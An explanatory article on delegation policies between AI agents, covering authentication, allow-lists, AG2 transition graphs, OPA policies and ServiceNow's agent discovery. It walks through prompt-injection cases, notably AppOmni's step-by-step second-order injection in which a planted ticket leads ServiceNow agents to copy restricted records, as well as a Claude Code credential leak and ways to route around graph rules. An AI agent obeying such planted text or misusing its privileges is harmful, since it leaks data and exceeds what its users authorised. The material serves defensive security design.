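# Which AI agents may delegate to which: authentication, allow-lists, forbidden pairs and trust between agents

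## What a delegation policy between agents decides

A delegation policy for AI agents is a set of rules about which agents may hand work to which others. An organisation that runs several agents, each with its own tools and access to data, has to decide which transfers of work the system will carry out, how an agent proves where a message came from, and how far the receiving agent should rely on the message. Computer scientists worked on similar problems in operating systems and networks long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

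An agent is a language model that can call tools, read data and send messages to carry out a task. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and starts again. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, which they call the harness, turns that text into actions and turns the outcomes back into input. Because the harness is code, it can block an action whatever the model has written.

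### Five agents in one office

An office might use five agents. A web reader fetches public pages and summarises them. A database agent queries the company's records, which include prices, sales and salaries. A writer drafts documents, and a mailer sends email from the company's address. A planner has no special tools and coordinates the other four. An employee asks the planner for a one-page comparison of the company's prices with a competitor's to send to a client. The planner gets the competitor's prices from the web reader and the company's own from the database agent, passes both to the writer, and gives the finished page to the mailer.

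The employee is the requester, the person the agents are acting for. The planner is an orchestrator, an agent or program that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. In each delegation, or handoff, one agent passes a task, and often some authority, to another. The handoffs from the employee to the planner and then to the mailer form a delegation chain.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines authority as the resources a party may access and the effects it may produce, and distinguishes it from the availability of a tool. The mailer can technically write to any address, including ones the employee did not have in mind. Permission at one step also does not carry over to the next. The database agent may read the price list, but someone still has to decide whether the list may be sent outside the company.

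### Who sent it, may they, and is it true

Suppose the mailer receives a message, apparently from the planner, with a page to send to a client. The message raises three separate questions, which people often treat as one when they discuss "trust" between agents.

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gave the questions of authentication and authorization their standard form. Authentication is the question "Who said this?" The system can answer it with a digital signature or a channel that only the planner can write to. Authorization is the question "Who is trusted to access this?" To answer it, the system needs a rule as well as a name. In the paper, a guard called the reference monitor examines each request and grants or refuses it. The counterpart in an agent system is an enforcement point, which is code outside the AI model that allows or blocks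 a message or action.

Neither check shows whether the content is true or well-meant. If the web reader reports that the competitor charges 40 euros, the signature proves only that the web reader sent the report. The page may be out of date, its owner may have planted the figure, or the model may have misread it.

The logic that Lampson and his co-authors built has a notation for this gap. They write $A \mid B$ for "A quoting B" and define it so that

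$$(A \mid B)\ \text{says}\ s \;\equiv\; A\ \text{says}\ (B\ \text{says}\ s).$$

B may never have said any such thing, since A "could be mistaken or lying". When the planner tells the mailer that the employee wants the page sent, the mailer has a quotation of this kind. A stronger relation, written $B \Rightarrow A$ and read "B speaks for A", would allow the mailer to treat the planner's statements as the employee's own. The rule for setting it up is strict:

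$$(A\ \text{says}\ (B \Rightarrow A)) \supset (B \Rightarrow A),$$

where $\supset$ means "implies". Only A can appoint B as its voice. A planner that announces its own appointment gains nothing by it, although plenty of agent systems accept roughly that announcement when one agent tells another what "the user" wants.

Zhou and Zhang conclude that information can shape a decision without conferring any right. A web page may supply facts for the comparison and a company directory the client's address, but neither gives permission to send the comparison to somebody else.

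Standards bodies have only begun to work on this. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists open questions for the public to answer under separate headings for authentication, authorization and prompt injection. One question is how to handle an agent that acts "on behalf of" someone. The draft leaves agents from untrusted outside sources to some later project.

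### The policy as a table

A simple delegation policy fits in a table with senders in the rows and receivers in the columns. In the table below, "yes" marks handoffs the office needs, "no" marks handoffs someone has identified as dangerous, and a question mark marks pairs nobody has considered.

| Sender | to planner | to web reader | to database agent | to writer | to mailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
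| Planner | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Web reader | ? | – | no | ? | no |
| Database agent | ? | ? | – | ? | ? |
| Writer | ? | ? | yes | – | ? |
| Mailer | ? | ? | ? | ? | – |

The format is a small instance of the access matrix, which goes back to Lampson's *Protection* (1971). The matrix's columns usually list files and devices, but Miller (1999) notes in his operating systems course slides that they can also list acting parties, because one party can have rights over another.

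Five agents make twenty ordered pairs of sender and receiver. The office permits five of these pairs, forbids two, and has not decided on the thirteen marked with question marks in the table. With an allow-list, the system refuses every pair that is not listed as permitted, so five pairs are open and fifteen are closed. If the office lists forbidden pairs instead, the system refuses handoffs only between those pairs, which closes two and leaves eighteen open. The two policies differ only on the thirteen undecided pairs, one of which, from the database agent to the mailer, is a direct route from the salary records to the outside world.

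The gap widens as the office adds agents. A sixth agent that can make payments creates ten new pairs. An allow-list blocks all ten until somebody approves them, while a list of forbidden pairs permits any that nobody has forbidden. Omissions from an allow-list are also easier to notice. If an administrator leaves out a needed pair, work stops and a colleague complains. If the administrator leaves a dangerous pair off a list of forbidden ones, work continues, and ordinary use will probably never reveal the mistake.

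An allow-list can still allow harm if an entry permits too much. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, describes a case from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had let one network diagnostic command run without approval. An instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to leak credentials through that command. A "yes" in the office table has the same weakness, since it covers any task the planner might give the mailer. The table also treats each pair separately, so a series of permitted handoffs can form a path that nobody would have permitted as a whole.

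The table also governs only tasks, not the results that go back to the agent that assigned them. The web reader may not be allowed to give the planner tasks, but the planner still regularly receives its summaries.

### Prompt injection

Those summaries matter because of prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve the application, and the model follows it.

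The title refers to an older attack, in which attackers typed commands in SQL, a language for querying databases, into the fields of web forms and the database ran them. Parameterised queries fixed this by preventing the database engine from interpreting anything the user types as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched page as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), from which they predict the next token. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Developers can put delimiters around outside text, label it or add warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes all of these as useful engineering, but not as a hard security boundary.

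Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside the models to find out why the labels don't hold. Developers tag each piece of text with its role, such as user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in the open model gpt-oss-20b and found that the model was identifying the speaker by the style of the text. Text in the style of the model's reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% under user tags.

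The gardening example is only one conversation, but other models showed a similar pattern, with text in a user's style still registering mainly as user text inside tool output. The classifier's measure of role confusion also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when measured confusion was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest.

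Not every hidden instruction hijacks an agent. In another test by Ye and colleagues, plain injected commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against most models. They attribute this to memorized attack patterns, and cite work in which people who adapted their attacks nearly always succeeded against models with excellent benchmark scores. If they are right, a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

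Not every instruction in outside text is an attack. An agent that has to follow a recipe, for example, should use the oven temperature it gives. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an action as the result of an injection through outside material only if the instruction behind it came from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's task.

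In the office example, the competitor's page contains a sentence about forwarding the price list to another address. The web reader includes it in its summary, and the planner treats it as a task and hands it to the mailer. The enforcement point authenticates the planner, finds the planner-mailer pair on the allow-list and lets the message through, even though the policy blocks the web reader from delegating to the mailer directly.

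### The confused deputy

The mailer has just used its authority for an outsider who had none. A program led into doing this is called a confused deputy. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it permission to write files there so that it could record statistics about its use. Users could also name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory as the compiler, and one user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

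Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that none of them works. A check for the billing file's name would miss the other sensitive files in the directory. A ban on the whole directory would shut out users with a legitimate right to write there. The code had been correct until the engineers added the licence. The compiler then held authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for that file, and the user had none. Delegation tokens for agents use a similar idea, together with attenuation, the rule that each handoff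 may reduce the authority passed on but never increase it.

For agents, Siu and colleagues put the condition in one line. Let $R$ be the set of permitted pairs, so that $(s_1, s_2) \in R$ means that $s_1$ may access $s_2$. An agent that accesses a target for a user is a confused deputy when

$$(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R.$$

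In one example, an employee asks an agent for everybody's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, for administrative work, and it runs the query. Authentication correctly confirmed the employee's identity, but nobody checked the employee's own permission when the agent acted.

The condition alone is somewhat too broad. Hardy's compiler met it each time it wrote its statistics, because it had a right to the statistics file that the user lacked, and the engineers intended it to write there. The billing file was different because the user had picked it as the target. Siu and colleagues' explanation covers this difference, since it defines the fault as the agent using its own permissions when it should have used the user's. To catch the fault, an enforcement point therefore needs a record of whom the agent is acting for and whose authority each action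 should draw on, which a table of senders and receivers does not contain.

They also reserve the term for authenticated users. David C applies it to prompt injection as well and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", arguing that engineers cannot repair it as they could the classical kind. The wider usage suits chains of agents better, because the party who benefits may be an employee or the author of a web page. David C also passes on the rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the office, a planner that had read the competitor's page would lose its access to the mailer. This would stop the attack, but it would also keep the comparison from reaching the client until a person approved the email.

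### What to ask of any policy

Policies are easier to compare if we ask the same four questions about each. The first is what the policy checks. It might check the sender's identity, the pair of agents, the content of the task, the requester's permission or the history of the chain, but few policies check all of these. The office table covers only the pair.

A delegation policy also depends on who checks the requests. If the model does, text that misleads it can also make the check fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as an untrusted component and sending every request through outside code that cannot be bypassed. This code enforces the policy as written, but the paper concedes that this does not show that the policy captures what the user wanted. A company that owns all the agents can fill in the whole office table, but Reid and colleagues point out that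 an organisation loses this control once its agents deal with agents that belong to others.

The default, meaning what happens to a pair or an action that nobody listed, decided thirteen of the twenty pairs in the office.

Finally, a delegation policy assumes that some agents are honest. This is a trust assumption, something the policy takes as true without checking, and it seldom appears in the table. In the office allow-list, four of the five open pairs start from the planner, which reads whatever the web reader brings back. The list therefore depends on the planner's honesty, even though it closes the other fifteen pairs.

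## AG2's transition graph: allowed and forbidden pairs in an agent framework

AutoGen is an open-source framework, a library of code for building systems of several agents. It lets a developer write a table like the office's into the program as a dictionary of permitted or forbidden pairs. Volunteers from several organisations continue the framework as AG2. AG2 was rebuilt for version 1.0 and keeps the original design as a separate package, AG2 Classic. According to AG2's *Release History*, Classic receives only critical and security fixes. The dictionary of pairs is a feature of Classic, and the current release uses other mechanisms.

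### Who may speak next

Agents in Classic work together in a group chat. AG2's *GroupChat* describes a cycle in which a manager picks an agent, the agent speaks, and the manager broadcasts the message to all the other agents. By default, a language model picks the agent. Delegating work here means giving another agent the next turn, so the rules apply to transitions, which are ordered pairs of the agent that has just spoken and the agent that speaks next. A transition graph is the set of transitions the developer permits, drawn as arrows between agents.

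AG2's *FSM Group Chat*, a post from February 2024, introduced two settings for this graph. (A finite state machine, or FSM, is always in one state and moves only along listed transitions. Here the state is the agent whose turn it is.) One setting is a dictionary that maps each agent to a list of agents. The other, the type, determines whether the listed agents are allowed or disallowed as the next to take a turn. To stop the web reader from handing over to the mailer, the office's developer would supply `{web_reader: [mailer]}` and set the type to "disallowed".

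The framework then inverts the dictionary into an allowed one. If $V$ is the set of agents in the chat and $D(s)$ the agents listed as disallowed after $s$, the allowed successors are

$$A(s) = V \setminus D(s).$$

In the office this leaves 19 of the 20 ordered pairs open. (The example of an unrestricted five-agent chat in AG2's *FSM* notebook has 25 transitions, because each agent may also follow itself.)

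After the inversion, a forbidden-pair list looks like an allow-list. Someone who reads the stored dictionary sees 19 permitted pairs and cannot tell the five that the office needs from the fourteen that are permitted only because nobody forbade them. The inversion also covers agents added later, so when the office adds its payment agent, all ten new pairs are permitted. An allow-list would leave them forbidden.

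If the developer forgets the dictionary, every agent may hand over to every other, and nothing looks broken. If the developer enters the five needed pairs but mistakenly sets the type to "disallowed", the framework forbids those five and allows the other fifteen. The office would notice this second mistake quickly, because the planner could no longer give anyone work.

The developers presented the graph as a way to reduce poor transitions and wasted tokens, not as a security measure. They argued that both problems increase with the number of possible pairs, which they said grows exponentially with the number of agents. The growth is actually quadratic, since $n$ agents have $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs. The number of routes through the agents does grow faster than exponentially, and routes matter more than pairs when someone is trying to get an instruction from one agent to another.

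### Pairs and routes

Call a series of transitions a route if no agent appears in it twice. With every pair open, a route from the web reader to the mailer can pass through any selection of the remaining agents, in any order. If there are $m$ remaining agents, the number of routes is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{m} \frac{m!}{(m-k)!},$$

where $k$ is the number of agents in between. The office has $m = 3$, which gives $1 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 16$.

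| Agents in between | All pairs open | Web reader to mailer forbidden | Hub and spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 15 | 1 |

Forbidding the direct pair removes one of the sixteen routes. The remaining fifteen include three two-step routes, one each through the planner, the database agent and the writer. Adding the payment agent raises the total to 65 routes, and the rule still removes only one.

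The developer would have to forbid at least four pairs to close all sixteen routes, because the direct route and the three two-step routes have no pair in common and each needs its own entry. Four entries are enough if they cover every pair that leads out of the web reader or every pair that leads to the mailer. Blocking every pair to the mailer would make it useless. Blocking every pair out of the web reader was possible in the original office, because the allow-list there governed only tasks and the web reader could return its summary without a permitted pair.

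A group chat has no separate way to return a result, so after the web reader speaks, another agent has to take the next turn, and the graph must allow that transition. The office could use a hub-and-spoke graph, one of the examples in AG2's notebook. The planner may hand over to any of the other four agents, and each of them may hand back only to the planner. This allows eight pairs, and the only route from the web reader to the mailer is through the planner.

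The planted instruction in the office took that route. With fewer routes, an attacker has fewer agents to try and the developer has fewer places to watch. But a rule about pairs of agents cannot distinguish the employee's tasks from planted ones, so designs such as SEAgent use rules over whole paths.

### The transcript everyone reads

In a group chat, the planted instruction can reach the mailer even if the planner never repeats it, because the manager broadcasts each message to every agent. The mailer receives the web reader's summary as soon as it is posted, including the sentence about forwarding the price list. When the planner later gives the mailer a legitimate page to send, that sentence is already in the text the mailer works from. The graph prevents the mailer from taking the turn directly after the web reader, but it doesn't keep the web reader's messages from the mailer.

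Confidential data can leak in the other direction. If the database agent posts salary figures in the chat, the web reader, the agent in contact with outside sites, also receives them.

AG2's *Customized GroupChat flows* shows the same effect in a game. Nine agents in three teams each start with a secret number of chocolates and have to find the total. Ordinary members may pass the turn only within their team, while the three leaders may also pass it to each other, so 24 of the 72 ordered pairs are allowed. In the printed run, C2, an ordinary member of team C, ends the game by adding the three teams' totals of 7, 6 and 7 to get 20. C2 could not pass a turn to anyone in teams A or B or receive one from them, but it could read their counts in the transcript.

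The current release lets developers control who sees a message separately from who speaks next. According to AG2 (2026), a sender can specify which agents see a message, and if it doesn't, everyone in the channel sees it. For stricter separation, agents can open a second channel with its own participants and log, which outsiders cannot read or discover. The office could put the planner and the web reader in one channel and the planner and the mailer in another. The mailer would then see only what the planner passed on, although the planner could still pass on the planted sentence if it failed to recognise it as planted.

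### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

The chocolate game's developers put the team rule both in the agents' prompts and in the graph, which also allows a small comparison between the two. Each agent can end its message with a tag that suggests the next speaker. B2, an ordinary member of team B, once suggested the leader of team C, which its prompt had forbidden. The graph allowed only B2's two teammates to speak next, and the turn went to B0, the leader of team B. B0 remarked on the mistake and passed the turn to team C's leader, as leaders may. The graph enforced the rule when the prompt did not, though this is one run of a counting game with nobody attacking it.

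A notebook for AutoGen 0.2.3, from before the framework had transition graphs, uses a similar rule. A1 leads A2 and A3, and B1 leads B2. A2 knows that $x = 9$, A3 knows that $y = 5$, and B2 has to find the product. The chat's opening message contains the instruction that agents may talk within their own team, but only leaders may talk across teams.

The notebook also contains code that picks the next speaker, but it doesn't always enforce the team rule. The code first looks for a suggestion in the last message. If the suggestion matches the name of any agent in the chat, that agent gets the turn, whatever its team. Otherwise, the code picks at random from the agents the team rule allows. If B2 had ended a message by suggesting A2, the code would have given A2 the turn, and only the wording of the prompt guarded against this.

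In the printed run, the code rather than the prompt kept the turns within the rule, though somewhat by accident. The turn passed from B2 to B1, A1, A2, A3, A1, B1 and back to B2, which gave the correct answer, 45. The log shows that the code treated everything after the tag as the agent's name, but each time the agent had written a whole question after the name. The lookup therefore cannot have found a match, and the code must have fallen back on the team-filtered choice. The agents' own suggestions did respect the team boundaries, but A1 broke another instruction in the prompt by suggesting two agents at once.

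Code also has a weakness, because it enforces only what it tests. AG2's guide to customised chats includes a second example in which an engineer agent writes programs, an executor agent runs them, and a human administrator must approve the plan first. A function written by the developer gives the engineer the turn if the administrator's message contains the word "Approve", so the reply "I cannot Approve this plan" would also pass. If the function has no case for the last speaker, it falls back on random selection, which is a default allow inside a workflow meant to be strict.

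Prompts and code can also do different parts of the same job. *FSM Group Chat* has five agents count to twenty, with a graph that allows seven of the twenty pairs. A short description of each agent specifies when it should speak, for example that the executor follows the engineer after a multiple of three. In the printed run, the model had two candidates at 15 of the 20 handoffs and followed the descriptions every time. The graph limits which agents can speak next, and the prompt guides the choice among them. That seems a sensible division for the office too. The office loses a little time if the model wrongly picks the writer over the database agent, but a handoff that could send the price list outside the company needs a limit in code.

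### The current release

AG2's *Overview* describes the new design as a hub with agents connected to it. All messages pass through the hub, which can refuse them. Developers can limit handoffs in a rule attached to each agent and in a graph attached to a conversation.

The rule attached to an agent can list whom the agent may address and who may address it. If a message breaks this rule, the hub refuses it and raises an error, according to AG2's *Hub & Identity*. The page shows only lists of permitted agents, with no equivalent of the old "disallowed" type. To forbid the web reader from addressing the mailer, the developer would have to invert the rule by hand and list the web reader's three other colleagues as permitted.

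This gives an in-between result when the payment agent is added. An illustration from AG2's beta period marks agents without a rule of their own as "default permissive", able to reach anyone. If that still holds, and a missing list means no restriction, then a developer who has written a rule only for the web reader leaves nine of the ten new pairs open, all except the one from the web reader to the payment agent. To get the effect of the old allowed dictionary, the developer has to fill in both lists for every existing agent.

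The lists identify agents by name, so they are reliable only if the hub checks who uses each name. By default, the hub accepts any agent under any unused name. AG2's developers consider this fine while all the agents run inside one program. Once other programs can connect, an outside agent could register as the planner, so AG2's server refuses to open an unauthenticated hub to other machines. AG2 users can require a secret key for each name or connect the hub to an existing identity system. According to the documentation, a valid token does not prove that its holder may use a particular name, so the code must also check that the token belongs to the name on the registration.

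Some settings in these rules have no effect yet. A developer can limit how many messages an agent sends per minute and which kinds of channel it may open. The hub stores both limits but enforces neither when it runs in the same program as the agents. The beta illustration showed the rate limit as one of the checks on every message. An administrator who reviewed only the configuration would wrongly assume that the hub enforced the limits.

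The graph attached to a conversation is the successor to the group chat. AG2's *Workflow* describes it as an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and a target, such as "after the web reader speaks, the planner speaks". The first rule whose condition holds determines the next speaker. If no rule applies, the conversation goes to a default target, which the developer can set to end the conversation. A rule in the new graph usually specifies a single next speaker, whereas the old graph gave the model a shortlist. AG2's *Migration · Group Chat* adds that the hub checks each message against the graph, so an agent cannot simply speak out of turn.

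A model can still influence the route through tool calls. A tool can return a handoff to a particular participant, which overrides the graph's rule for that tool. In AG2's example, the developer fixes the recipient inside the tool, and the model supplies only a reason. If a developer instead let the model fill in the recipient, the model would decide where the task goes.

The other way is through shared variables, which a rule's condition can read. Any participant can change these variables, even during another agent's turn. Suppose the office's graph gives the mailer the next turn whenever a variable called "ready" is true. A web reader with a tool for setting variables could then give the mailer the next turn by setting "ready" to true, without handing it anything.

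In February, Microsoft (2026) invited users of its own version of AutoGen to move to a new product, Microsoft Agent Framework, and by July Microsoft (2026) had declared the framework's patterns for coordinating agents stable. Developers can build a graph themselves, in which connections called edges carry messages between the parts, or use a pattern called magentic, in which they supply a goal, a manager and a set of specialists. In magentic, the manager decides how the team works and largely controls the handoffs among its members.

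### A forbidden pair in an outside policy

Developers can also keep the rules outside the framework, in a separate program that answers requests for permission. abi-core's *A2A Validation* documents this for abi-core, a library for building agents. Before one agent calls another through the library, abi-core sends the names of both, the start of the message and its length to Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine. The example policy in the documentation refuses everything by default, grants a few permissions, and denies one pair by name. Adapted to the office, it could look like this:

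```
default allow := false

allow if { input.source_agent.name == "planner" }

deny if {
    input.source_agent.name == "web-reader"
    input.target_agent.name == "mailer"
}
```

The first permission lets the planner reach every agent, including any added later. When the payment agent joins, one of its ten new pairs, from the planner to the payment agent, is allowed without anyone having approved it, even though the default is to refuse.

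The denial has no effect at first, because no permission covers the pair from web reader to mailer and the default already refuses it. It starts to matter when somebody adds a broad permission, such as one that lets every agent reach the mailer. For the web reader, "allow" and "deny" are then both true. OPA evaluates them separately, and the calling program has to combine the results. The test query in abi-core's documentation checks only "allow", so it would return true here. The page does not specify how the library combines the two in operation.

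When an allow rule and a deny rule conflict, a common convention is that the denial wins. Under Docker's *Organization network access policies*, which govern the outside connections of isolated development environments, a matching deny rule blocks the connection before any allow rule is considered. A developer using OPA can get the same result by granting permission only when no deny rule applies. AG2's workflow graph instead settles conflicts by order, but its documentation is inconsistent about that order. According to one passage, rules with higher priority numbers run first, while according to another, lower numbers are checked first. A developer who relies on priorities should test how the graph handles a conflict.

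An outside policy also needs a default for when the policy service is down. In strict mode, abi-core refuses every call it cannot check. In permissive mode, it allows those calls, so during an outage every pair is allowed, including the one the policy explicitly denies.

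## ServiceNow Now Assist: agents that could find and recruit each other by default

AG2 lets any agent hand off to any other if a developer forgets to define the transition graph. Administrators of ServiceNow's Now Assist could allow the same thing without seeing a list of pairs, because the product derived the permitted handoffs from where the agents were published.

ServiceNow sells an online platform that companies use to run internal services such as IT support. Employees file tickets, which the platform stores as records in tables. The platform's AI features were called Now Assist until May 2026, when ServiceNow combined them with other products under the name ServiceNow Otto (ServiceNow, 2026).

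### Teams, discovery and privileges

Much of the public account of how these agents find each other comes from AppOmni, which sells security software for online business services. In a November 2025 article, its head of research, Aaron Costello, gives three conditions for one agent to call on another. The language model behind the agents must support discovery, as both models available to customers did. The two agents must be on the same team, and the platform automatically puts agents on one team when an administrator publishes them to the same chat assistant. The agent receiving the work must also be marked "discoverable", which is the default on publication.

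Two components then work in the background. The ReAct Engine manages the flow of information and assigns tasks. When it needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one among the team's discoverable agents, which nobody has chosen one by one.

Written as a rule about pairs, a sender $s$ can pass work to a receiver $r$ when

$$\text{team}(s) = \text{team}(r) \quad \text{and} \quad r \text{ is discoverable}.$$

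If the office published its five agents to one chat assistant, all 20 pairs would be open, including the one from the web reader to the mailer. Turning off discovery for the mailer would close the four pairs that lead to it. An administrator might not think to do this, because ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* explains the setting only in terms of users, saying that a discoverable agent runs when it matches what a user has typed. Anyone who wants staff to reach the mailer through the chat would leave discovery on, which, according to AppOmni, also makes the mailer available to the other agents. ServiceNow also lists a setting that controls discovery across the whole chatbot, but with its "never" option the chatbot answers questions without using any agents.

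ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* describes two ways to set an agent's privileges. By default, an agent runs as a "dynamic user", with the roles of whoever invoked it. An administrator can instead give it an "AI user", an identity whose roles stay the same whoever invokes the agent. Separate access lists determine who may invoke an agent, and the documentation warns that people often mistake these lists for limits on what the agent can do.

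Limiting an agent to the permissions of the user who invokes it is a reasonable default against the confused deputy problem. If an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everybody's salary, the agent cannot open the database either. But the default assumes that the person who invokes an agent is also the source of the instructions it follows.

### From a ticket to a restricted record

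Costello's attack broke that assumption with a second-order prompt injection. The attacker plants text in a record without ever talking to the agent, and the text takes effect later, when an agent working for someone else reads the record.

For the test, Costello used two agents that ServiceNow supplied with the product. One read support tickets in order to summarise and categorise them. The other could read, create and update task records, including tickets. He published both to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. He then created a user who could file tickets but could not read other people's, and filed a ticket as that user with instructions hidden in the description. The attack went as follows:

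1. The administrator asks the categorising agent to deal with the new ticket, and the agent reads the planted text.
2. The text asks for the contents of a second ticket, which the low-privileged user may not open, and for a change to the first ticket. The categorising agent has no tool for making the change.
3. The Orchestrator searches the team and finds the record agent.
4. The agents read the second ticket with the administrator's privileges, and the record agent copies its contents into the first.
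5. The low-privileged user opens the first ticket, which is his own, and reads the copied text.

In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where the platform could send email, to mail the contents of records to an outside address. AppOmni describes these tests more briefly and gives no success rate for any of the attacks, so the results show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would work.

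Every identity in this sequence was correct. The administrator had logged in, the access list had correctly kept the low-privileged user out of the second ticket, and the agents did only what the administrator was entitled to do. The fault appears when Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy is applied with the first ticket's author as the user, because the agent following his instructions is allowed to open the second ticket and he is not.

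David C's rule of thumb, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it processes, would have stopped the attack. Write $P(u)$ for the permissions of the person who invokes the agent and $P(w)$ for those of the person who wrote the text. After reading the ticket, the agent would hold only

$$P(u) \cap P(w),$$

which does not include the second ticket. The rule has a price here too. Support staff need to change fields that the people who file tickets cannot, such as a ticket's category, so the agent could no longer finish some of its ordinary work.

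### The settings and the injection filter

Teams, discoverability and a model that supports discovery were all defaults. The attack also needed the agents' tools to run without a person confirming each action, which AppOmni does not list as a default. The Hacker News reported that attackers could exploit "default configurations", which is right about how the agents found each other. But a customer who had set the record agent's tools to require confirmation would have had a chance to stop the copying.

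ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests. ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection*, last updated in July 2025, explains that the feature detects and logs attempts, and that blocking is an additional setting. AppOmni does not specify whether blocking was on. The filter may have missed the planted text, or it may have detected and logged it but let the agents continue. ServiceNow describes the blocking option as blocking the AI-generated response, which may not stop a tool that is about to change a record.

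In either case, the filter was the only control that checked the text. The rules on teams and privileges could not distinguish the administrator's request from the stranger's.

ServiceNow's security staff told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and the company updated its documentation. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also reports that ServiceNow confirmed the design was deliberate. Costello himself told The Hacker News, "It's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options," and he found it alarming because it was expected.

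### AppOmni's interest in the finding

AppOmni had a commercial interest in the finding. On 19 November 2025, the day it published the finding, AppOmni (2025) announced AgentGuard, a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents and is meant to block attacks of this kind. Costello's article recommends monitoring and suggests AgentGuard for it.

The mechanism is better supported than the claims about its scale. ServiceNow had good reason to deny the mechanism but called it intended, and its documentation confirms that agents run with the invoking user's roles. Costello said that organisations that were not examining their settings closely were "likely already at risk", but AppOmni gave no count of exposed customers.

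Costello demonstrated the attack on agents he had deployed himself, and it has no known victims. ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Warns of Severe RCE Vulnerability in AI Platform* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a different ServiceNow flaw in July 2026. That flaw let outsiders run code on the platform and did not involve agent discovery.

### Which step each fix would have broken

AppOmni recommends putting agents into separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. In the demonstration, the Orchestrator would then have found no agent on the categorising agent's team that could change a record, so the copying would have failed, although the planted text would still have reached the categorising agent.

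Separating agents into teams works less well when one agent can do the damage alone. The record agent could both read and change tickets, so an administrator who asked it about the planted ticket would have exposed it to the attack without another agent recruiting it. AppOmni accepts that separation only limits the damage to what the agents in one team can do. Separation can also make work harder. If the office split its agents into a team of two and a team of three, the number of open pairs would fall from 20 to 8. But the price comparison needs the web reader, the database agent and the mailer, and if the split separated them, somebody would have to carry results between the teams by hand.

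Under supervised execution, a person must approve a tool's action before it happens. AppOmni recommends it for every tool that can create, read, update or delete records or send email. It would have stopped the attack when the record agent was about to write only if the administrator had noticed something wrong. The administrator might not have, because the agent was updating the ticket they had just asked about, as they would expect. Opening an unrelated ticket was more unusual, so supervising reads would have given the administrator a better clue, though a person who has to approve every read will probably soon approve them without looking.

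The third recommendation concerns a property that overrides supervision. According to AppOmni, when this property is on, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously. It is off by default, and nothing in AppOmni's account suggests that Costello turned it on. Leaving it off doesn't directly block any step of the attack, but it prevents supervised tools from running autonomously without notice. Checking the setting is therefore mainly useful to customers who rely on supervision.

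AppOmni suggests monitoring agents by comparing the original task with the tools they used. A categorising job that ends with text being copied from another ticket should stand out. To prevent the leak, the monitor would have to detect the mismatch and block the record agent before it wrote to the ticket. If the monitor only raised an alert, the low-privileged user could read the copied text before anyone responded. AppOmni says AgentGuard can block attacks, but neither its article nor its announcement contains test results.

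The platform also has a kill switch, which ServiceNow designed for runaway repetition. By default, 25 different records must each trigger it five times within one time window, and even then it only issues a warning. An attack that touches two tickets would not reach that threshold.

### Role masking

In December 2025, a month after AppOmni's article, ServiceNow added a control that AppOmni had not listed. An agent's builder must now list the roles the agent may use, and an agent that runs as a dynamic user gets only the invoking user's roles that are on the list. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, calls this role masking and presents it as a general improvement, without linking it to AppOmni's finding.

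ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* sets out how the masks combine. When a workflow (a predefined sequence of agent tasks) invokes an agent, the platform applies the workflow's mask first and the agent's second. If $R_u$ is the set of roles the invoking user holds, and $M_w$ and $M_a$ are the roles on the two lists, the agent runs with

$$R_u \cap M_w \cap M_a.$$

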